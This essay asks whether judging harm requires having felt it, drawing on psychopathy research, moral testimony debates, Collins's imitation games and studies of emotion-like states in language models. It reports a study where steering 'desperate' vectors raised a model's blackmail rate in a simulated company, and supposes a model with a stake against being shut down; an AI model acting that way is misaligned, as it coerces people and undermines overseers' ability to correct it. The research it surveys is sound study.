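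Research on psychopaths' moral judgement is less clear than its reputation suggests. Most people distinguish moral offences, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class, and say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopaths in secure hospitals did not make this distinction. They treated breaches of convention as moral offences too, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 offenders with a forced-choice version that made this strategy less useful. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders did, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

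This weakens the claim that people need ordinary emotions to apply moral concepts correctly, at least in easy cases. It barely weakens the claim about concepts, because a sentimentalist can reply that a psychopath who calls hitting "wrong" means only that other people call it wrong. Psychopaths also have some emotions, such as anger, and feel their own pain.

Brain injuries provide better evidence that a loss of emotion can change verdicts. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which people need for normal social emotions. The patients were unusually willing to approve of acts such as killing one person to save several, though their judgements of other kinds of dilemma were normal. Whether their judgement had got worse is a moral question, and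 a utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being, could say it had improved.

### Functional emotions in language models

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Lazar asks whether a morally competent AI that felt nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. He also raises the possibility that a model's moral judgements involve circuits that work like emotions, which might support sentimentalism. He leaves both questions open.

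Such an AI would refute the claim that a judge needs feelings to apply moral concepts correctly, but not the claim that having those concepts depends on feelings. Similarly, the comedy club manager doesn't show that people could have invented jokes without a sense of humour. Language models learned to talk about right and wrong from people who felt guilt and pity. A sentimentalist can say that the models' competence comes from those people, as MedEthEx's came from the ethicist who trained it.

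Lazar's other possibility depends on what researchers find inside models. A functional emotion is a state that plays the causal role of an emotion, whether or not the system feels anything. In the most discussed study, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for such states in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains the method. The researchers gave the model short stories in which a character has a particular emotion and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. For each of 171 emotions, they calculated

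**v** = (average activations on stories about that emotion) − (average activations on stories about the other emotions).

The resulting list of numbers, **v**, is an "emotion vector". The main way the vectors differed from one another correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The researchers also tested a vector's effect on behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model worked. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, while the reverse lowered it to zero.

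The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these states function as emotions. A person's fear lasts for a while, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They argue that the vectors only influence what the model writes, as any other feature of the context does, so the model has learned to represent emotional concepts. Williams similarly objects that the same vectors are active whether the emotion belongs to the model's own character, the user or someone in a story, whereas being in pain is very different from thinking that someone else is. An actor has to keep track of how much pain his character is in, but he doesn't feel it.

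This objection matters less for judging harm than for deciding whether models suffer. A referee has to recognise a fighter's distress but doesn't have to feel it. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model a message from someone who had taken a painkiller. As they raised the stated dose from safe to dangerous, the model's activations shifted away from pleasant emotions and towards unpleasant ones. The message named no emotion, so the model was responding to the danger itself. Its training text surely included accounts of overdoses, though, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a kind of harm that nobody has written about.

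Other researchers have looked for states that affect what a model chooses. Earlier experiments found that some models give up points in a game to avoid an option described as painful, but *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) notes that they might be reacting only to the word "pain". Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment that rules this out. A model wrote several short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had it reprocess the text, adding a pleasant or unpleasant vector only during the passages about one zone. They switched the vector off and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was the same in every condition, but the model tended to prefer a zone it had processed with the pleasant vector and avoid one it had processed with the unpleasant vector. The effect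 was robust in five of the seven models tested.

The preference was about as strong when the passages described another person's visit, and the model expected a third person who had never been to either zone to share it. Berg and Kaiser therefore think the model treated the pleasantness as a property of the zone rather than as a memory of how it had felt there. They leave open whether the model felt anything.

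None of these experiments shows that a model needs such states to judge harm well. A more direct test would be to suppress the vectors and check whether the model became worse at estimating how much an injury matters but not at other reasoning. Some evidence suggests that emotional content makes models less reliable. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of moral situations. Models generally judged an act more acceptable when the added emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative, and the effect reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no verdicts. People who judged the cases showed no such systematic shift. The more capable models were less affected.

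### What follows if models feel nothing, or something

If models feel nothing, then by premise 2 they don't know what suffering is like. They may still judge harm accurately, because they can learn a good deal about how bad it is from people's reports. We should be most suspicious of their estimates when a description leaves out how the victim reacted, as the accident clips did. Researchers could test this by describing the same injury to a model with and without the victim's reaction and comparing its estimates with those of people who have had the injury. Such tests are probably the only way to get direct evidence about a judge that feels nothing, since even psychopaths and people who can't feel pain have some feelings.

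If models do feel something, they might meet a weaker requirement, that a judge must have had some bad experiences but not necessarily the one being judged. But their feelings might be nothing like ours. A model has no body, so whatever state it is in when it repeatedly fails at a task may be a poor guide to what a punch in the ribs is like. It would be hard to find out how similar its feelings are to ours by asking it, because it learned to describe feelings from people. Feelings can also bias a judge. A model that disliked being shut down, for example, would have a personal stake in whether people may shut models down.

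## What moral knowledge testimony can pass on

A language model learns from many people who have had experiences it may lack. Suppose a retired boxer writes in a memoir that his trainer wronged him by sending him to spar while he still had headaches, and a model is trained on the memoir along with thousands of other writings about boxing. A mother then asks the model whether her son's trainer is wrong to make him spar a week after a knockout, and it answers that he is. Only the boxer was acquainted with what he was judging. If his moral knowledge can reach the mother through the model, the model's answer could deserve weight even though the model has no acquaintance of its own.

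Testimony can clearly pass on the medical part of the answer, since people learn about concussion from books all the time. Philosophers disagree about whether it can pass on the moral part, and most of their debate concerns human speakers.

### The debate about moral deference

Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, quotes an example from the philosopher Guy Fletcher. On your way to a boxing match, you meet a friend you consider reliable. She tells you the stadium is on 21st Street, and you believe her. She then tells you it is wrong to watch boxing, so you believe that too and go back to your hotel. Most philosophers who discuss such cases find the second belief odd but not the first. Pessimists think moral deference really is worse than relying on someone for directions, and optimists disagree.

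One possible explanation is that the friend cannot give you moral knowledge at all. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, finds the arguments for this unconvincing. Some moral knowledge is practical, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising, and may be as hard to learn by being told as knowing how to swim. But the claim that one should be kind is an ordinary proposition, which a speaker can pass on. Identifying people who are right about moral questions in general is also hard, but Hills points out that a listener needs only someone with the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand.

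Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, adds a case in which there is little reason to doubt the speaker. If you lost your memory and discovered that you used to believe your wife's name was Lanie, you should probably believe it again. But it would seem strange to readopt a former belief that abortion was wrong just because you once held it, even though you would have no reason to suspect your former self of trying to manipulate you.

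Most pessimists therefore grant that deference can give knowledge, but argue that it fails to give something else. For Hills, this is moral understanding, which consists of abilities such as explaining a verdict and working out what its reasons imply in a new case. Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person acts for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change just because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth. Robert Hopkins takes the stricter view that a norm like the one he suggests for art forbids people to use moral knowledge from testimony unless they themselves grasp the grounds for it.

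Hazlett, in *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries*, doubts that there is such a norm. He imagines a naive soldier who thinks soldiers should always follow orders but is too repelled by a massacre to take part. She may know that taking part would be wrong without understanding why, and it is hard to see what is wrong with her believing it. Hazlett also argues that knowledge from testimony does not compete with understanding, because being told that something is wrong often prompts people to find out why. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, but argues that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. Hills's position is fairly close to this. She thinks a virtuous person would rarely trust pure moral testimony, but that some people do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

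Howell thinks the problem with moral deference lies in the character of the person who defers. He imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about streets. He thinks there would be something wrong with people who simply deferred to it, even if we knew it was reliable. He doesn't conclude that they should stop using it, because the risk of acting wrongly might almost always outweigh the reasons against deferring. But someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad reveals an existing defect, since she evidently lacks the feelings and intuitions she would need to recognize this herself. Deference can also make it harder for her to become virtuous. The app's answer doesn't make her care about suffering, and her new belief may be so poorly connected to her other beliefs that she can't see what it implies in the next case. Hills replies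 that beliefs from other sources can have the same faults, since a person may "just see" that helping the needy is right without caring much about it. Accepting a reliable speaker's word may also be a first step towards a better-integrated outlook.

Optimists think the usual examples are misleading. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) discusses a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if it means ruining his expensive suit. Sliwa argues that his ignorance disturbs us, not his asking. In one of her more ordinary cases, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more wedding money from the richer set of parents. Asking seems sensible because they have a stake in the answer and so distrust their own judgement. If they accept the friend's verdict, they accept a moral claim on her word. David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference* and argues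 that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, which sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy* (Lillehammer 2014) denies that moral testimony raises any distinctive puzzle.

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate pessimism, on which moral deference is sometimes right but needs a justification. Convenience is a good enough reason to let a friend work out the tip, but not to let him decide for you whether a war is just. She attributes this difference to people's commitment to governing their moral community together. Her view suggests a worry about AI that is unrelated to acquaintance. If everyone took their moral view of boxing from the same system, they would no longer be working out a shared view together, however accurate the system was.

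Ordinary people seem to share some of the pessimists' unease. Brick asked about 450 people in the United States to read about Eleanor, who becomes a vegetarian after a friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their feelings about her at 3.60 on average if she had thought it through herself, but at 2.86 if she had simply believed her friend. They were also less inclined to say that she was being true to herself if she had simply believed her friend. In a second study, participants' feelings about her did not depend on whether she deferred about how to cook meat. Brick also describes an earlier study by James Andow, in which people were less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge if it came from testimony rather than first-hand experience, but made no such distinction for descriptive beliefs. Something like an acquaintance requirement may therefore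 be part of common sense, though Andow found signs that people were responding to how much disagreement and deception they expect on moral matters.

This does little to support the argument from acquaintance, because the pessimists' complaints are mostly about the hearer. If the mother defers to the model, they can object that she does not see for herself why the trainer is wrong. But they could make the same objection if she deferred to the boxer, who is acquainted with sparring.

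One of Howell's characters, Urkel, resembles a language model. He knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he asks Google Morals whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain. Once he has enough such answers, he can explain and justify verdicts at any length. Howell thinks Urkel is "seriously deficient" as a moral agent, and we might think the same of a model. But Urkel could still give good advice, as long as the answers he starts from are correct.

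### Relying on people who have been there

Karen Jones described the most discussed case of justified deference in "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999). As Wiland (1999) recounts it in a review, Peter has lived for two years in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous vote. Women in the house have rejected several men as sexist. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it, and he often cannot see why the women object. He thinks it would be irresponsible just to trust their judgement, so he moves out. Jones thinks he should have accepted the women's word.

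The natural explanation is that the women had experienced sexism and Peter had not. Curtis gives a simpler version of Jones's case in *Moral Testimony*. Sally leaves a party feeling uncomfortable about one of the guests. She struggles to explain what was wrong with his offhand comments, and Ted, who was with her all evening, noticed nothing. In both versions, the speaker cannot easily give reasons that the hearer can check, so he has to decide whether to take her word.

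Wiland objects that Peter would have borrowed only the non-moral fact that the applicant treated men and women differently. Peter already believed that such treatment is generally unjust, so he could have drawn the moral conclusion himself. Jones (1999) replied that gender affects almost all our norms for dealing with one another, so Peter couldn't use that principle to pick out the sexist cases. Her reply seems right, because a man who holds doors open only for women also treats the sexes differently, and the housemates were presumably objecting to something worse.

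Sliwa compares this sort of judgement with reading X-rays. A doctor has to see many X-rays before she can tell signs of disease from harmless blotches, and people may need to experience many unfair situations before they can recognise the less obvious ones. Someone who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice than an only child, though Sliwa cautions that no background guarantees the skill. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she criticises Hills's account of moral understanding for failing to explain why first-personal experience is important in achieving it. So an optimist about testimony can still think that acquaintance matters a great deal.

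Jones's case supports the idea that acquaintance can make someone a better judge. But if Peter should have believed the women, he must have been able to learn what they knew without sharing their acquaintance with sexism. He could then have passed that knowledge on by telling a housemate who had missed the interview that the applicant was sexist. But he would not have gained the women's ability to judge, so if another man had applied while they were away, Peter would have been almost as helpless as before.

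In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes transmission, which gives a learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, a method of teaching that gives first-hand knowledge. Peter would have received the women's verdict by transmission. A medical student who studies thousands of X-rays, each with an expert's diagnosis, learns to read new ones herself. A model's training resembles the student's in some ways, since its text describes a vast number of situations and what people thought of them. The model may therefore be able to extend the women's judgements to new applicants, which Peter could not do. But the student looks at the X-rays themselves, whereas a text-trained model has only what somebody wrote about the situations.

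### What reaches the page

The boxer leaves much of what he knows out of his memoir. He may be unable to explain how he could tell that a sparring partner was hurt. He may not mention that fighters hide their headaches from doctors, because he assumes his readers know. He may also keep quiet about a trainer who is still a friend or might sue him. A reader from the same gym could fill in some of these gaps, but a model can't distinguish between them. It might treat silence about a common abuse as a sign that the abuse is rare.

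Many boxers never write about their lives in the sport. A champion can hire a ghostwriter, but few publishers want a memoir by a man who lost most of his fights, and a man with advanced dementia can't write one. So the people boxing harmed most are among the least likely to describe it. Relatives can describe some of what happened, but not what it was like for the fighter.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026), a thesis on how philosophers should think about what AI systems tell us, includes such losses in a list of parallels between AI systems and human sources. Gaps in training data correspond to a person's ignorance. A system that gives too little weight to marginalised people's views or ways of speaking corresponds to a listener whose prejudice makes him give a speaker too little credit. A model trained on few women's accounts of subtle sexism might therefore be in Peter's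 position, but without his awareness that he was missing something.

### How many independent reports there are

A model that learns from many writers has one clear advantage over Peter: some of the writers' individual mistakes will cancel out. How much this helps depends on how independent the mistakes are. Boxing writers read one another, repeat the same stories and mostly love the sport, so they are likely to share many errors.

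A standard result in statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large number of reports. Suppose that *n* people each estimate the same quantity, such as the share of professional boxers who suffer lasting brain damage. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the *n* correlated reports are worth:

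*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A thousand reports are worth a thousand independent ones if *r* is 0, but only one if *r* is 1. If *n* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.1, then *m* = 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding more reports of the same kind would hardly help, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 10. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of writing about boxing. The correlation is between people's errors, not between their reports, so reports are not worth less when writers agree because they all saw the same thing correctly.

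On the same illustrative numbers, ten reports would provide about as much evidence as the other thousand if the errors in them were unrelated to one another and to the boxing writers' errors. The ten might come from women in different countries who had nursed retired fighters. But they would make up only about 1% of the total, so a system that weighted every report equally would almost ignore them.

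A language model can describe the nurses' or the promoters' view on request, so it doesn't simply average what it has read. Its own verdict probably depends partly on how often each view appeared in its training text and partly on its raters' preferences, but neither measures how independent the reports were. The formula applies only loosely to verdicts such as "boxing should be illegal", which are not estimates of a quantity. Still, an error that most writers share can distort a verdict as it distorts an average.

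### From the model to the user

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's best-known example suggests that a model could pass on moral knowledge without having moral beliefs. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of her book, describes Stella, a devoutly Christian fourth-grade teacher who believes in creationism but recognises that there is overwhelming evidence against it. She teaches her pupils evolutionary theory anyway, and they seem to gain knowledge that she lacks because she doesn't believe the theory. Lackey concludes that we learn from a speaker's words rather than from her beliefs. Critics reply that Stella learned the theory from people who knew it to be true, so the pupils' knowledge still came from someone who had it.

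A model could pass on knowledge on either view. If words are what matter, it makes no difference whether the model believes them, and if someone earlier in the chain must have had the knowledge, the boxer did. The example also seems to work for moral knowledge. Imagine an army instructor who privately thinks morality is made up, but who teaches recruits from a good manual that it is wrong to shoot prisoners. Recruits who believe him seem to know this as well as recruits with a sincere instructor do. They may not understand why it is wrong, but pure testimony has this limitation whoever gives it.

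Stella, however, can tell which account the evidence supports, and biologists agree on the basics of what she teaches. A model has learned from the boxer's memoir, but also from promoters who said that he was fine. If it were equally likely to repeat either account, the mother would get the right answer only by luck. To be like Stella, a model needs something in its training that makes it favour knowledgeable sources. Agreement among doctors may be enough to do this for the dangers of concussion, and agreement probably also helps with easy moral questions, such as whether a trainer may lie to a fighter about his brain scan. But careful people disagree about whether to ban boxing, and the credentials problem makes it hard for a developer to tell which of them the model should follow.

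Stella intends to tell her pupils something. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and Bell presumes that current AI systems have no genuine mental states, so they don't literally testify. Some philosophers have responded by redefining terms such as "epistemic authority" or inventing new ones such as "AI-testimony". Bell thinks this does little to help people decide which systems to rely on. He proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier, just as scientists use one system as a model of another.

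Bell uses three conditions, adapted from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, to judge whether such an analogy is sound. The AI system and the human testifier must have similar observable features, those features must explain why the human has the property we are interested in, and no known difference between the two may prevent them from explaining it in the AI. For example, a layperson choosing between two human experts can look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, because these bear on which expert is likely to be right. AI systems have track records and biases too, so Bell thinks a similar method would work for choosing between them.

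Bell also lists differences, such as that an AI system can't be sincere and doesn't live with the consequences of its mistakes. We could add that it has no acquaintance with most practices. This seems harmless when the question is what fighters have written about headaches, since we would trust a librarian who had read the same books. It could matter when the question is whether a particular remark was sexist, because experience may have made the women in Peter's house reliable. So the analogy doesn't settle whether acquaintance is necessary, and Bell accepts that the analogy's soundness depends on the question.

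The mother is worse off than Peter in one respect. Peter knows whose word he is being asked to take, and he can see why the women might be better placed to judge than he is. The mother can't tell whether the model's verdict on the trainer comes mainly from fighters, doctors or people who have never been inside a gym. It helps that a model that searches the web can cite sources, but those sources may not be what shaped its answer.

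The model also has little information about the mother. Jones distinguishes testimony about what is right or wrong from advice, which tells a particular person what to do. Giving advice typically requires detailed knowledge of the person, so Jones thinks it is appropriate mainly between people who are close, except when a matter is so pressing that anyone should do the same. Strangers can pass on testimony if the hearer has good grounds for trust. On this view, the model is a better source of testimony that the trainer is acting wrongly than of advice on whether the mother should take her son out of the gym, where he may have his only friends.

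Users can reduce how much they take on trust. Howell finds it less troubling to ask a priest to weigh values one already holds, such as honesty and respect for one's parents, than to adopt a new basic value on someone's word. The mother could likewise tell the model what matters to her and ask how it bears on the decision. She could also ask for reasons. The model might explain that a second blow is especially dangerous before the brain has recovered, and that a boy can hardly refuse his trainer. She can check the medical claim elsewhere and see for herself why the boy's difficulty in refusing counts against the trainer. As Fileva points out, once she understands well enough why the trainer is wrong, she presumably no longer believes it on the basis of testimony. But asking for reasons works only when someone has put them into words. If a verdict depends on something that people notice but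 struggle to explain, as Sally did at the party, the mother would have to take the model's word for it without knowing whose judgement it was passing on.

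## How much language alone can teach about experience

If William James was right that words cannot convey blue to a blind man, they may also fail to convey exhaustion, fear and being hit. A language model that has only read about boxing would then lack something that every boxer knows. James's claim is hard to test directly, because nobody can compare one person's guess about blue with another person's experience of it. But researchers can check whether people who lack an experience talk and judge differently from people who have had it, and they have run similar checks on language models.

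### Fluency without practice

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, separates two abilities that usually go together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as building a detector or winning a fight. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of the people who do that work, which someone can gain by talking with them for years. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a community needs both talk and practice to develop its language, but that an individual can learn to understand the community's world completely through talk alone. They mean the kind of understanding that shows in conversation. For example, an interactional expert on boxing who could not dodge a punch could still discuss as well as any trainer whether a fighter should have dodged one.

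The idea came from Collins's argument with Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had remarked that we would not understand a talking lion. One reason might be that lions, whose knees bend differently from ours, have no use for chairs. Collins replied that what matters is whom the lion lives with. A cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs as it learned the language, even though it could not sit on one. His human example was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but, according to Sacks, spoke fluently.

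Collins and Evans's boldest claim is that, in principle, an interactional expert can do as well as a practitioner in any test that involves only language. They admit this is hard to test. Someone may fail because they haven't spent enough time with practitioners, or pass because they learned from watching as well as talking. If the claim is true, it weakens the argument from acquaintance, because people give moral advice in language too. Years of conversation might teach an outsider to discuss boxing as a fighter does, including what makes fighting worthwhile to him.

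### Questions about gravitational waves

Collins tested the claim on himself. In 1972 he began studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time, and from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. One question was whether a metal bar and the mirrors of a laser detector would keep moving after a wave had passed. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven said they could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

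Collins fooled two of the nine judges and left the others unsure, though a news report, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), said he had fooled the panel. The judges could not ask follow-up questions, and the test involved only one sociologist, who was unusually dedicated. But the judges were specialists who knew that one respondent was not a physicist, and none of them picked him out.

By 2015 Collins was going to only about one of the physicists' meetings a year, and he took a more elaborate test to see how much he had forgotten. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from their department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work answered the same eight questions. Markers gave each answer from one to four points without knowing who had written it. The table shows the average totals out of 32.

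| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers. He had apparently learned more about gravitational waves by talking to specialists than the astronomers had by working in a neighbouring field.

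Collins also marked the answers himself. One question asked why a future detector should go underground, and he thought the physicists had got it wrong. His own answer had been right ten years earlier, but the physicists had since changed their minds and he had not noticed. He concludes that interactional expertise decays without constant contact with the experts. A language model has the same problem once its training ends, though a web search may partly make up for this, as a short conversation could for Collins.

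### Passing as someone who sees

The imitation game can also test whole groups. A judge types questions to two hidden people, one from the judge's own group and one pretending to be, and tries to work out which is which. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that judges could not distinguish people well socialised in a group's language from full members of the group, but could identify those who were not.

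Their best-known players were colour-blind. The researchers scored each version of the game as follows:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / number of games

An undecided judge counts only towards the number of games, and a ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than chance. According to slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, the ratio was 0.05 when colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and 0.33 when colour-blind judges questioned people with normal colour vision who pretended to be colour-blind. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's explanation that colour-blind people have been immersed in the language of colour perceivers all their lives. People with normal vision have had no such immersion in the talk of colour-blind people.

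Most colour-blind people see some colours, so this is a fairly easy case for Collins. Blindness is a harder case, but the pattern was the same. The ratio was 0.13 when blind people pretended to see, and 0.86 when sighted people pretended to be blind. In one game the judge asked about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that rules on whether a tennis ball was in. Four other judges later read the exchange and split evenly over which player was blind. One of them doubted that details such as Hawk-Eye's margin of error in millimetres had been published in audio form, so he thought a respondent who knew it had to be sighted.

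A third comparison helps separate the effect of hearing others talk about an experience from the effect of having it. People without perfect pitch (the ability to name a note on hearing it) could not pass as people who have it; the ratio was 0.73. Like the blind players, they lacked the experience they were pretending to have. But hardly anyone grows up hearing as much talk about perfect pitch as everyone hears about what things look like.

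Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, point out that judges in the original game wrote their own questions, some of which were probably harder than others, and that the analysis treated results as independent even though some people played several roles. In their version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other participants, including some sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, then judged each description separately. Arsal and colleagues conclude that people immersed in a group can pick up its unspoken knowledge.

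If Collins's explanation is right, how convincingly a language model can write as a member of a group should depend on how much of that group's talk is in its training data. That data contains far more text by sighted people than by blind people. A model may also be much more convincing as a boxing fan than as a journeyman boxer, who is paid to fight and usually loses, because journeymen seldom write memoirs.

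### Whether fluency needs a body

In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) debate how much of this depends on having a body. Selinger argues that Collins underestimates how far experts depend on their bodies, and challenges him to show how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language. He points out that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back. Collins accepts that his evidence does less to show that the body is irrelevant than he had thought. But he replies that Selinger's argument requires only a vestigial body, and that researchers should ask how much people can extrapolate from very little sensory experience. Dreyfus thinks both have a point, but that Collins still misses how important bodily engagement is for full understanding.

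Evidence from the workplace is also hard to interpret. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more exposure to practical work tend to understand a field better. Collins and Evans reply that these people also hear more of the practitioners' talk, which could explain the difference just as well. Collins still holds in *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016) that language is at least as important as bodily practice for our understanding of the world, and often more important.

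Language models have since become fluent without bodies, which seems to answer Selinger's challenge. It does not answer Dreyfus, who was concerned with full understanding and could say that the models have only fluency. Their fluency is also awkward for Collins, who agreed in the 1990s that computers could not be intelligent, though his reason was that nobody could socialise them. He has since added that Madeleine had a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies and speech, and that computers lack this advantage.

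Collins's successful players also had plenty of experience to draw on. A blind person discussing tennis has probably heard a ball bounce and felt one hit her hand, and Collins, like most people, had studied something like physics at school. Their results support the idea that someone can understand a practice without acquaintance with that particular practice. This is a good reply to the worry that models lack acquaintance with a particular practice, but not to the broader worry that they are acquainted with nothing.

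### What people born blind know about appearance

Studies of people born blind show in more detail what language can convey about a missing sense. In 2019 the psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues Judy Kim and Giulia Elli compared what 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people knew about how animals look. Participants put animals in order of size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

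This was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their mistakes suggested that they inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that a bat has fur and is shaped something like a bird. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that patterns in how people use animals' names contain a good deal of information about appearance. Blind people might therefore pick up some of it from language without being told it or inferring it from the kind of animal.

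In 2021 Bedny's group found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But blind and sighted people reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, gave similar explanations, and made similar inferences about invented objects. Language seems to have taught blind people how colour works more reliably than which things have which colour.

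A language model has read that bananas are yellow far more often than any blind person has heard it, so it should make fewer mistakes of that sort. The findings about inference may be more relevant to moral judgement. Someone who has only read about boxing might infer from what she knows of pride, money and competition that fighters will hide injuries from doctors, even if no memoir mentions it. She would be most likely to go wrong where a practice differs from similar ones for no reason an outsider could guess.

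This evidence doesn't show that people born blind know what yellow looks like. They can still judge that it is wrong to repaint stop signs green, because what matters is how drivers use the colour. Suffering matters largely because of how it feels, so blind people's understanding of colour is only weak evidence that language can convey what someone needs to know about suffering to make moral judgments. More relevant is the study of patients who cannot feel pain, in which the patients rated injuries described to them much as other people did.

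### How language models rate words

Language models let researchers study what text can teach a learner that may have no sensory experience. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. The models received the same instructions as the human participants. Seven scales, such as how good or bad the thing is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine, did not mention a particular sense or body part. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a given body part. For the word "flower", for example, a model had to rate how much people experience flowers by smelling them.

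The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. They made this comparison for all four models on every scale, and counted the cases with no credible evidence that the model agreed less well.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons in which the model did as well as a person |
|---|---|
| No particular sense or body part | 16 of 28 |
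| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Actions of body parts | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the sensory and action scales, and it matched people on all seven of the other scales. So the models learned much more from text about how people value things than about how people perceive and handle them. This is mildly encouraging for moral judgement, which depends heavily on what people find good or bad, although people can like something without thinking it right.

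GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues found that the ratings from the models trained on images were closer to people's, especially on scales related to sight. The more closely people's ratings on a scale tracked their ratings for vision, the more these models tended to improve on the text-only ones. This accounted for about 70% of the variation across scales in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM. Images seemed to help with touch too, perhaps because people can often handle the things they see.

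The comparison cannot show that images caused the whole improvement, because the companies had not disclosed how else the models differed. GPT-4 also came much closer than GPT-3.5 to the human benchmark on taste, which a model can hardly learn from pictures. It nearly reached the benchmark on sensations inside the body, while the other three models fell far short. A better model may learn more from the same kind of text.

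Ratings are also an indirect measure of experience. A model could learn that people experience flowers largely by smell without having any idea of the smell. A match with human ratings therefore shows that text can teach facts about how people experience things, but it is not evidence against James's claim.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted these into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and associations with other words. The researchers then calculated how closely each model's mix of categories tracked the human mix from word to word. The best model's correlation was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between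 two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. A second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result.

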